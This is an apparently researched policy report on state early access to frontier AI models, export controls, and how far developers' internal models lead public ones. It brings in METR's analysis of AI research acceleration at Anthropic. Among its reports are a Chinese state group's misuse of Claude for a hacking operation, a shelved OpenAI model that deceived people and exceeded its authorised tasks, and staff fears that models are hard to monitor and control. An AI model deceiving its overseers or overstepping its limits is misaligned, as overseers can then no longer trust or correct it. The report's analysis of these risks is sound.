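Renting gives the supplier a say in how the customer uses the product. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that in late February the War Secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned government employees from using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Yet the government used Mythos Preview that spring, so officials evidently found the model hard to do without.

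The other way states get early access is through testing institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier was added. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were extremely strong, so it is odd that the same department had shut the model down. The British institute also tests models from several developers. These institutes learn what a model can do, but a country without a contract may still be unable to use it for a ministry's daily work.

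### China's position

China is the country these controls most clearly target, but it depends least on the systems they restrict. Its companies publish the weights of many of their own frontier models, the best of which are some months behind the leading American ones. China's government also sees models early, in its case because the law requires it. Since 2023, companies have had to file many generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, though the assessment deals largely with political content.

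Excluding a country from the market doesn't stop a determined state from using American models. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's AI to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The group had built its own software around a model that was on general sale. Better customer checks might have caught the group sooner, but an export ban wouldn't have helped much if the group was already hiding its identity.

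Chinese models are the obvious substitute for countries that have no frontier developers of their own and no place on an American list. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. A country that uses these models gets one that nobody can switch off, which matters more after June. But it doesn't get the newest abilities, and unless it has enough chips of its own, it will still depend on somebody else's data centre.

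Other countries are trying to build their own models. RUSI lists a planned British "sovereign" frontier model, with the arms maker BAE Systems among its backers, and regional projects such as Latam-GPT and South-East Asia's SEA-LION. These can serve local languages well, but they are much less likely to match Mythos, because so few companies have the computing power to train such a model.

### The blurred satellite signal and the 40-bit key

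The US government has given the public a weaker version of an important technology before. From 1990 it added errors to the civilian GPS signal to stop enemies from using it to aim weapons. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres, compared with roughly 20 for military ones. The government turned the errors off during the Gulf War because the army was short of military receivers and soldiers were using civilian ones.

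On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ended the policy of degrading civilian GPS, which became up to ten times more accurate overnight. By then anyone could cheaply remove most of the error. A receiver at a known location can measure the signal's error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a free service that did this, so one part of the government was paying to undo what another part was doing. The military had also shown that it could deny the signal to users in a single region, so it no longer needed to degrade it for the whole world.

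Encryption is the closer parallel because the government discriminated by country. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and only products with short keys, typically 40 bits, were easy to export. Netscape therefore made one web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for foreigners. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number a snooper might have to try, so the American version had 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many.

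In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Less than two years later the Berkeley student Ian Goldberg broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign governments were among the customers who got the weaker product. The international edition of the office software Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only 40. Swedish officials who relied on the software found out in 1997.

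The Clinton administration dropped most of the limits in January 2000. In 1999, a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so American companies were losing sales under rules that didn't keep strong encryption from anybody. Online shops also needed strong encryption, and a federal appeals court had ruled that encryption source code could count as free speech. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, which by then took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing power to break.

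Both restrictions collapsed once people could get round them cheaply or buy something as good elsewhere. Chinese open-weight models might undermine restrictions on AI in the same way. But a 128-bit key was good enough for almost any purpose, so once foreigners could get one, nothing was left to restrict. AI models keep improving, so the government can move the restriction to each new one. By the time a foreign model matches Mythos Preview and makes it pointless to restrict, there is a Mythos 5.2 to restrict instead.

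The GPS case also suggests a better design. Jamming the signal in one region served the same purpose as blurring it for everyone, and it harmed other users much less. Fable's classifiers are similarly narrow, whereas the June directive cut Canadians off from AI help with spreadsheets and translation in order to keep Chinese spies from obtaining exploits.

### Who should decide

The security argument for letting the state go first is fairly strong. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and somebody has to be first. Government agencies run many of the systems attackers would most want to enter. They also know things about foreign hackers that companies don't, so they may recognise a dangerous ability that a company's own tests miss. An outside check also makes it harder for commercial pressure to determine whether a model is released.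 Some of the secrecy is reasonable too, because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers work out which abilities to look for in other models.

The weak point is that the NSA exploits software flaws as well as defending against them. An agency that learns of a flaw before the software's maker does can report it or keep it for spying. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Windows for more than five years. In 2017 somebody leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw, and within weeks criminals and North Korean hackers had adapted it. The resulting WannaCry attack hit some 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. With thirty days of exclusive access to a model like Mythos, the NSA could find many such flaws. The order's clearinghouse is meant to get flaws fixed, but the order doesn't require the NSA to hand over everything it finds.

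RUSI objects more to how governments are arranging state access than to the access itself. The think tank calls the process "securitisation", which means treating an issue as so grave a threat that a small group may decide it without the usual political debate and disclosure. It asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded parties have. Under the US order, the NSA's director sets the threshold, the criteria are classified, and the text provides no appeal for excluded parties. RUSI contrasts this with the AI Act, a public law that specifies when the AI Office may demand information and test a model.

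RUSI also worries that, with no common standard, each developer has to negotiate with Washington alone. A developer that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk is poorly placed to refuse. Being a trusted partner is also valuable, so a developer may agree to more than it would under a rule that applied to everybody. The events of June fit this description, with one developer under a legal order, another complying with a request, and different terms for each. The Office of Rep. Liccardo made a similar point in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), warning that the directive might set a precedent for the whole industry.

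A government can do most of what RUSI asks for while keeping the tests themselves secret. It can classify its hacking benchmark and still publish its legal authority, a deadline for each decision and a way to appeal. Anthropic, which had more reason than most to resent the June directive, wrote on the day it arrived that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Public rules don't guarantee quick access, though. The EU had passed its AI Act two years before Mythos appeared, and its cybersecurity agency still waited five months for access.

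## How far ahead are the models that developers keep for themselves?

When the European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that ENISA had Mythos 5, most of Anthropic's employees had been able to use some version of Mythos for more than six months. People describe such a lead as months of delay before release, a gap in points on a capability index, or a list of tasks that only the internal model can do.

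The lead of a developer's private model over its public one can be measured in time or in points on an index, and the two measures often give different results. A developer might hold back a model for six months that is only slightly better than the one it sells. Another might release a far better model after only three weeks, but its staff would have a large advantage during that time. An index also averages over many subjects, so two models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in one of them.

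### How long outsiders wait

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI's staff had the finished model for less than seven months, because it still needed post-training and testing. OpenAI also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. But Redwood Research thinks that developers now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition, and that their employees no longer learn about new abilities much earlier than everyone else.

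Acharya and Delaney write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that labs are increasingly keeping systems well ahead of the public ones to themselves. They give the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 in early August 2025 but planned to hold back for months a separate model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Each account may be right about a different kind of model. Competition forces a company to release its next general product, but a research prototype that excels at olympiad problems may not be a product. OpenAI's olympiad model was an experiment, and if few staff used it for their own work, it had no release lag in the strict sense.

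Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely before anyone else could. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much code each person at the company contributes and marks when its main models arrived. Mythos Preview has two marks, one for internal access and one for release, while every earlier model has only one. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* dates the internal access to late February, based on a METR chart that dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

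| Model | Who was waiting | From | Until | Lag | Source for the lag or its starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The public | End of pre-training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Redwood Research |
| o1 | The public | Late 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | Redwood Research |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | The public | July 2025 | Still unreleased in August 2025 | "Months", as planned | Acharya and Delaney |
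| Mythos | Project Glasswing's first members | Late February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 6 weeks | Brinton |
| Mythos | The public, as Fable 5 | Late February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 15 weeks | Brinton |
| Mythos | ENISA | Late February 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Up to 28 weeks | Brinton |

The last three rows count Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 as one model. Glasswing's members got Mythos Preview in April, and the other two groups got versions of Mythos 5, so the rows show how long each group waited for a model of that class.

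The wait was longer than 15 weeks for some customers. The export controls cut off access to Fable 5 after three days, so anyone who hadn't tried it by that Friday waited about 18 weeks. Customers who wanted a working exploit couldn't get one from Fable at all.

Some of the delay comes from preparing a model for public release rather than from secrecy. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the work involved. The developer has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for things customers want and its own researchers don't need, such as designing PowerPoint slides. The developer's staff can start using the model before any of this is finished.

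Others put the usual lag lower, at two to six weeks for small updates and one to three months for models built on a new pre-training run. Fable's 15 weeks is slightly above the top of the second range. Small updates are far more common than new pre-training runs, and people remember GPT-4, o1 and Mythos partly because they took so long to come out, so the typical lag is probably shorter than the table suggests.

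An average of release lags also leaves out models that developers never release. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some employees of the two companies fear their strongest models are too dangerous to release. If those models are never released, the average lag could fall even as the public gets further behind.

### What five points are worth

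An index can compare models that nobody has released, as long as somebody inside the developer runs the tests. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known results under this rule:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, five extra points of capability raise a score of 50% to about 62%, but a score of 95% only to about 97%, so the index needs hard benchmarks to tell the best models apart. Because the index fits all models and benchmarks at once, it can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

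Epoch AI can score only models that have enough public results. Its database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, for instance, and has no score for it. Anthropic scores its own internal models with the AECI, a version of Epoch's index that includes some of Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of AECI scores for Anthropic's internal and public models. Brinton, who wants developers to do research only with models they have released, used the chart to calculate the gap. For each day from late February to late September, he subtracted the score of Anthropic's best public model from that of its best internal one. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Fable was off the market.

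An average like this can hide large swings. Suppose staff have a model that is eight points better than the public one for 60 days, then the developer releases it and everybody has the same model for the next 40. The average gap over the 100 days is 4.8 points, although the actual gap was always either eight points or zero.

Five points on Epoch AI's index is roughly the gain from one update of a flagship model. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.3, and Anthropic released them about ten weeks apart. Most people who used both would have noticed an improvement, but few would have considered Opus 4.6 a different technology.

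Open-weight models offer another comparison, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). On the face of it, the gap between the models available to Anthropic's staff and those available to its customers was smaller than the gap between its customers' models and open-weight ones.

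Eight points in four months is two points a month, so Anthropic's five-point lead amounts to about two and a half months. But the four-month figure depends on a lenient rule, which Epoch AI explains in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Every score has a margin of error, so Epoch AI draws many possible scores for each model and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the draws. If the open-weight model needed the higher score outright, the lag would be six months, and Anthropic's lead would amount to almost four months.

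Closed models have also improved more slowly than two points a month. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, Anthropic's lead would be worth about five months. Anthropic has improved faster, however. METR estimates that the company's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Two and a half months is therefore plausible for Anthropic, but it is nearer the bottom of the range than the middle. The public's 15-week wait for Fable 5 also falls within the range.

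These conversions are all approximate because the AECI and the ECI use different benchmarks, so a point on one need not equal a point on the other. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its own internal tests, which would raise their AECI scores above what an independent evaluator would give them. This might affect the gap less than the scores, since Anthropic's public models would get the same advantage, unless the newest models are tuned more closely to those tests than the older ones were.

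Brinton's average also depends on the dates he chose. His period begins when Anthropic's staff got Mythos, an unusually large improvement, so the public starts unusually far behind. A period beginning a year earlier would probably give a smaller average.

Brinton also compares Anthropic's staff with Anthropic's customers, but the public can buy models from other companies. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored about two points more on Epoch AI's index than Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best public model. So until Fable 5 came out in June, the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public was probably about two points smaller than his method suggests.

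Other developers could have larger leads, but there is no comparable chart for OpenAI or Google. The evidence on Anthropic is also incomplete. The company had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help its competitors. Anthropic has also published a long risk report on its models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, calls it a moderately positive surprise, assuming the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

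### Why the same lag can mean a bigger lead

Lag and lead are related by a simple formula:

gap = rate of progress × lag

If models improve by two points a month, a lag of two and a half months leaves customers five points behind the developer's internal models. If progress speeds up to four points a month and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to ten points. Patel makes this argument without the figures, and it is the main reason to be careful with release dates, since a company can truthfully report that its customers wait no longer than they used to even as those customers fall further behind.

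Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the change coming around April 2024. Mira Murati played down the labs' lead in 2024, when the faster period had only just begun. At the faster rate, the same lag would amount to nearly twice as many points.

The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, grows by doubling, so the formula needs a power instead of a product:

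internal horizon ÷ public horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. Its latest estimate, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is about 3.6 months. Over a year, horizons would grow a little over threefold at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one. The table shows how much longer the internal model's horizon would be at each rate.

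| Release lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.15 times | 1.30 times |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.78 times |
| 7 months | 2.00 times | 3.85 times |

At the current rate of progress, a three-month lag gives the internal model a 78% advantage in the length of tasks it can handle, up from 35%. To keep the advantage at 35%, the developer would have to release its models in less than seven weeks. A seven-month delay like GPT-4's would matter much more now, because a model held back for that long could handle tasks almost four times as long as the best public model could.

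Kinniment and colleagues found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, or roughly three working days for a skilled person. By the formula, a developer's model that was three months ahead would have a horizon of about 48 hours, or roughly six working days.

The 78% advantage is more reliable than the 48-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. METR had averaged the times of only the people who succeeded and treated the result as exact. Including the people who failed made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every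 version. With a three-month lag, a 10% change in the doubling time would put the advantage between 69% and 90%.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might also affect the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional.

A ratio of time horizons is also a poor measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's frontier models are well past that range, so a factor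 of 1.78 now probably represents more improvement than it would have when models could manage only tasks of a few minutes.

The formula also assumes steady progress, whereas models arrive one at a time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Mythos Preview was a jump of more than eight months of ordinary progress. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more computing power than the trend would predict, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. If the estimate is right, people without access in April were missing about eight months of improvement, though they got a comparable model two months later. The formula gives a reasonable average over a year or two but can be badly wrong in any given month.

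### What unreleased models have done

In November 2026, an unreleased AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The location of those zeros determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, and mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for more than a century and a half. The result makes it hard to believe that the public is only two and a half months behind.

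But a proof alone isn't enough to tell how much of the success is due to a better model and how much to more computing power. Suppose an internal model solves a very hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the public model solves it once in 2,000. A developer that runs the internal model 5,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one solution, and would still have a 92% chance with the public model. A subscriber who can afford 20 attempts with the public model has a 1% chance. Nearly all of the difference between the developer's chances and the subscriber's is due to the number of attempts, though the subscriber would naturally conclude that the developer has a vastly better model. This applies especially to mathematics, where software can discard thousands of failed proofs.

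Developers also choose which results to announce. If a model fails on nine famous problems and solves the tenth, the public hears about the tenth. Testing a public model on that problem later doesn't show whether it is equally capable, because it may have learned the published proof. A fair comparison would give the private and public models the same unsolved problems and the same budget, then count how many each solved. This would be expensive, but a developer could do it for every model it held back.

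GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest general model when it came out in August 2025, so an index might have found only a small gap between the models the company had and those its customers could use. But that year's olympiad result showed a considerable gap in competition mathematics. Internal models are probably furthest ahead in fields like this, where automatic tests can check the output.

Leads differ between tasks even within hacking, where Epoch AI found clearer evidence of Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits than in finding flaws. The gap also varies for open-weight models, which trail by four months on the general index but by six to seven months in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

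A small lead can also matter a great deal if it takes a model past a threshold. For an attacker, a model that almost takes over a machine may be useless. The lead matters less once weaker models pass the same threshold. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

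An unreleased model may also be unreliable. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

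A capability index mostly measures whether a model gets the right answer, so deceptive behaviour might not lower its score. But it would make the model less useful, because somebody would have to check its work. Suppose a stronger agent takes one hour to finish a job that takes the public model two, but an engineer then needs an extra hour to check that the agent did nothing it shouldn't have. The developer saves no time on that job, even if the agent scores several points higher on the index.

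It is also unclear whether a shelved model should count towards the gap, because the gap depends on what a developer uses. GPT-6.1 Astra counts only if OpenAI's researchers relied on it for their daily work, rather than just testing it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so most customers faced a delay of about a month.

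## Will the gap between internal and public models widen?

From late February to early June 2026, most of Anthropic's employees could use Mythos, while nearly all its customers had only versions of Claude Opus. Some of those employees were building the next model. If Mythos made them faster, the next model arrived sooner, and they could then use that better model to build its successor. Outsiders doing similar research with Anthropic's models had to use an older one.

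This feedback can widen the gap between internal and public models even if developers release each model as promptly as before, because the gap equals the rate of progress times the release lag. The lag might also grow if developers come to see less reason to release their best models.

### What a newer model is worth to a researcher

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that comes close to comparing the internal and public models of that spring. Participants were randomly assigned Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment used a single task with a result that is easy to time, and the advantage may be smaller in work where the hard part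 is deciding what to try.

A researcher who works 1.8 times as fast doesn't make models improve 1.8 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on how much computing power the developer trains it with, and on "compute multipliers", which are better methods that get more out of the same chips. Faster researchers contribute only to the second. To find better methods they also have to run experiments, which take chips as well as labour. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and chips matter equally:

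speed of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, researchers who work 1.8 times as fast would improve their methods about 1.34 times as fast (√1.8). If half of all progress comes from better methods and half from bigger training runs, models would improve about 17% faster. A developer that kept this advantage for a year would gain roughly two extra months of progress, which is useful but wouldn't leave a rival with similar chips far behind.

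The 17% is only the benefit of having a newer model than somebody else. Having AI at all speeds up research by much more, and this larger effect is what raises the rate of progress.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on that rate comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

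METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free tokens, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague check that person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The numerical estimates come from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

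| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which, according to Brinsa, covers only the margin of error in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of question difficulty, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's pace has hardly changed, while 2.9 would mean that it makes almost three years of its former progress every year.

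METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

It is also hard to tell a lasting acceleration from one big jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single leap and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. That is much harder to argue once the chart includes the newer internal models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. In that version the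 pace still rises, but by less than in METR's main estimate.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

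Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses the formula above to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become. If better methods used to account for half of all progress and training compute grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. With the same chips for experiments, that requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller effect and gets a range of four to nine. Easy improvements run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra's rough guess for October is about ten.

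Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) instead looked at how much code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

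Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. The argument concerns the chips that run experiments, not those used for final training runs. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula similar to Cotra's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. Under this formula, four times as much labour with the same chips makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while four times as much of both makes it four times as fast. In the second case, AI alone would explain only about 38% of the increase. This is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, though an incentive to add chips doesn't prove that Anthropic added them in that proportion.

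Whether the acceleration continues depends on its cause. If it needs ever more chips, it will slow when growth in the chip supply slows, but if it comes mainly from AI, each better model could bring a further speed-up. Cotra says that if it compounds this way, a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. It also removed estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can examine the AECI chart and argue about the 1.9 figure, as dprkay did, but they can't do the same for the 80% figure or for METR's finding, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the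 next year.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment.

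The public also learned late about the size of the speed-up from AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

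METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders waited 16 weeks for METR to publish that view, about as long as they had waited for Fable 5.

### Half the tasks at OpenAI

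OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development".

A 46% success rate would let a researcher work at most 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54), compared with 1.3 times at March's rate. This assumes that agents do 46% of the researcher's work and take up none of the researcher's time, while the other 54% takes as long as before. The limit would be 4 times at 75% and 10 times at 90%, so the last tasks to be automated would speed up research far more than the first.

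The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and researchers probably hand over the tasks that suit agents best. It could also be larger, if agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. At Anthropic, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

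### Why a leader might stop releasing

In a December 2026 essay, Patel argues that the release lag will also grow, because the drawbacks of releasing a model will increase for the leading developer and the benefits will shrink. Preparing a model for the public takes time that could go into building the next one, and losing that time sets a developer back further when research is moving faster. Patel also thinks AI is only a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. Each release might then provoke a backlash from voters or the government, which a company might avoid by quietly using the model for its own research instead.

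A company that thinks it will be the first to build superintelligence expects to earn far more from that than from selling its current model for a few extra months. Patel therefore proposes a rule that would let a developer build with a model only after the public has had it for 90 days.

The argument depends heavily on what executives believe, because a company will give up sales only if it is confident that it is ahead and that the payoff is near. A company in second place has good reason to release its best model to win customers.

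Safety concerns might lengthen the delay before public release even for a company that wants to sell its strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. They worry that the models are becoming hard to monitor and control. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some people suggest outsiders could still get finished products based on them.

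Some staff fear the opposite, that executives will put profit first and release models that aren't ready. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

Mills's sources also call the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, but the report gives no measurement. In METR's chart, two internal models differed from public models with the same dates by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress by dprkay's calculation. The sources may have had newer models in mind. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a journalist, so the interviews can't show how common the doubts are. Still, companies do face the choice the story describes, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier.

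### What holds the gap down

Most developers fund their work by selling access to their models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated in May 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. More revenue pays for more chips, which make the next model possible. A developer that stopped selling access would have to persuade investors to cover all its costs. Anthropic went public in November, so its shareholders would also see the loss of revenue.

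A company can keep earning revenue from its previous model for as long as customers can't find anything better, so the pressure to release its best model comes from competitors. In April, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was better than anything Anthropic had generally available. The gap between a developer's best model and what the public can use can't exceed the developer's lead over the best rival that still releases its models. If METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together reflect a real difference, Anthropic's rivals will constrain it less over time. But the difference may be due to how METR fitted the scores.

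If all the closed developers stopped releasing models, the public would still have open-weight models, the best of which are about four months behind the best closed models on sale. Todd notes that competition from open-weight models also holds down prices. However, other developers can't distill a model that is kept internal. This gives the leader another reason to keep its models internal, and would probably make open-weight models improve more slowly.

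Researchers also take ideas with them when they leave, as Karpathy and Murati did when they left OpenAI. California, where most leading American developers are based, voids nearly all non-compete agreements. Researchers can't take the weights or the chips to a new job, but they remember which experiments worked. Anthropic's concern that METR's evidence might help competitors suggests that this kind of knowledge is worth a lot. But it helps rival developers first, and the public benefits only when one of them releases a model.

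The shortage of chips limits the rate of progress. Under Cotra's formula, multiplying labour by ten without adding chips makes methods improve only about 3.2 times as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to program may still have to wait days for computing power, and the results may be useless. But the same shortage could lengthen the release lag. A chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time, so as AI makes research more productive, a developer has more reason to move chips from customers to its own staff.

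### Four ways it could go

The figures below start from the recent trend in METR's chart, which dprkay puts at about 29 points a year. At that rate, a two-month lag leaves the public 4.8 points behind, close to the average gap of about five points between Anthropic's internal and public models in 2026. In the scenarios where the rate doubles, the doubled rate applies from the start of the year, while in those where the lag doubles, it grows steadily from two months to four during the year.

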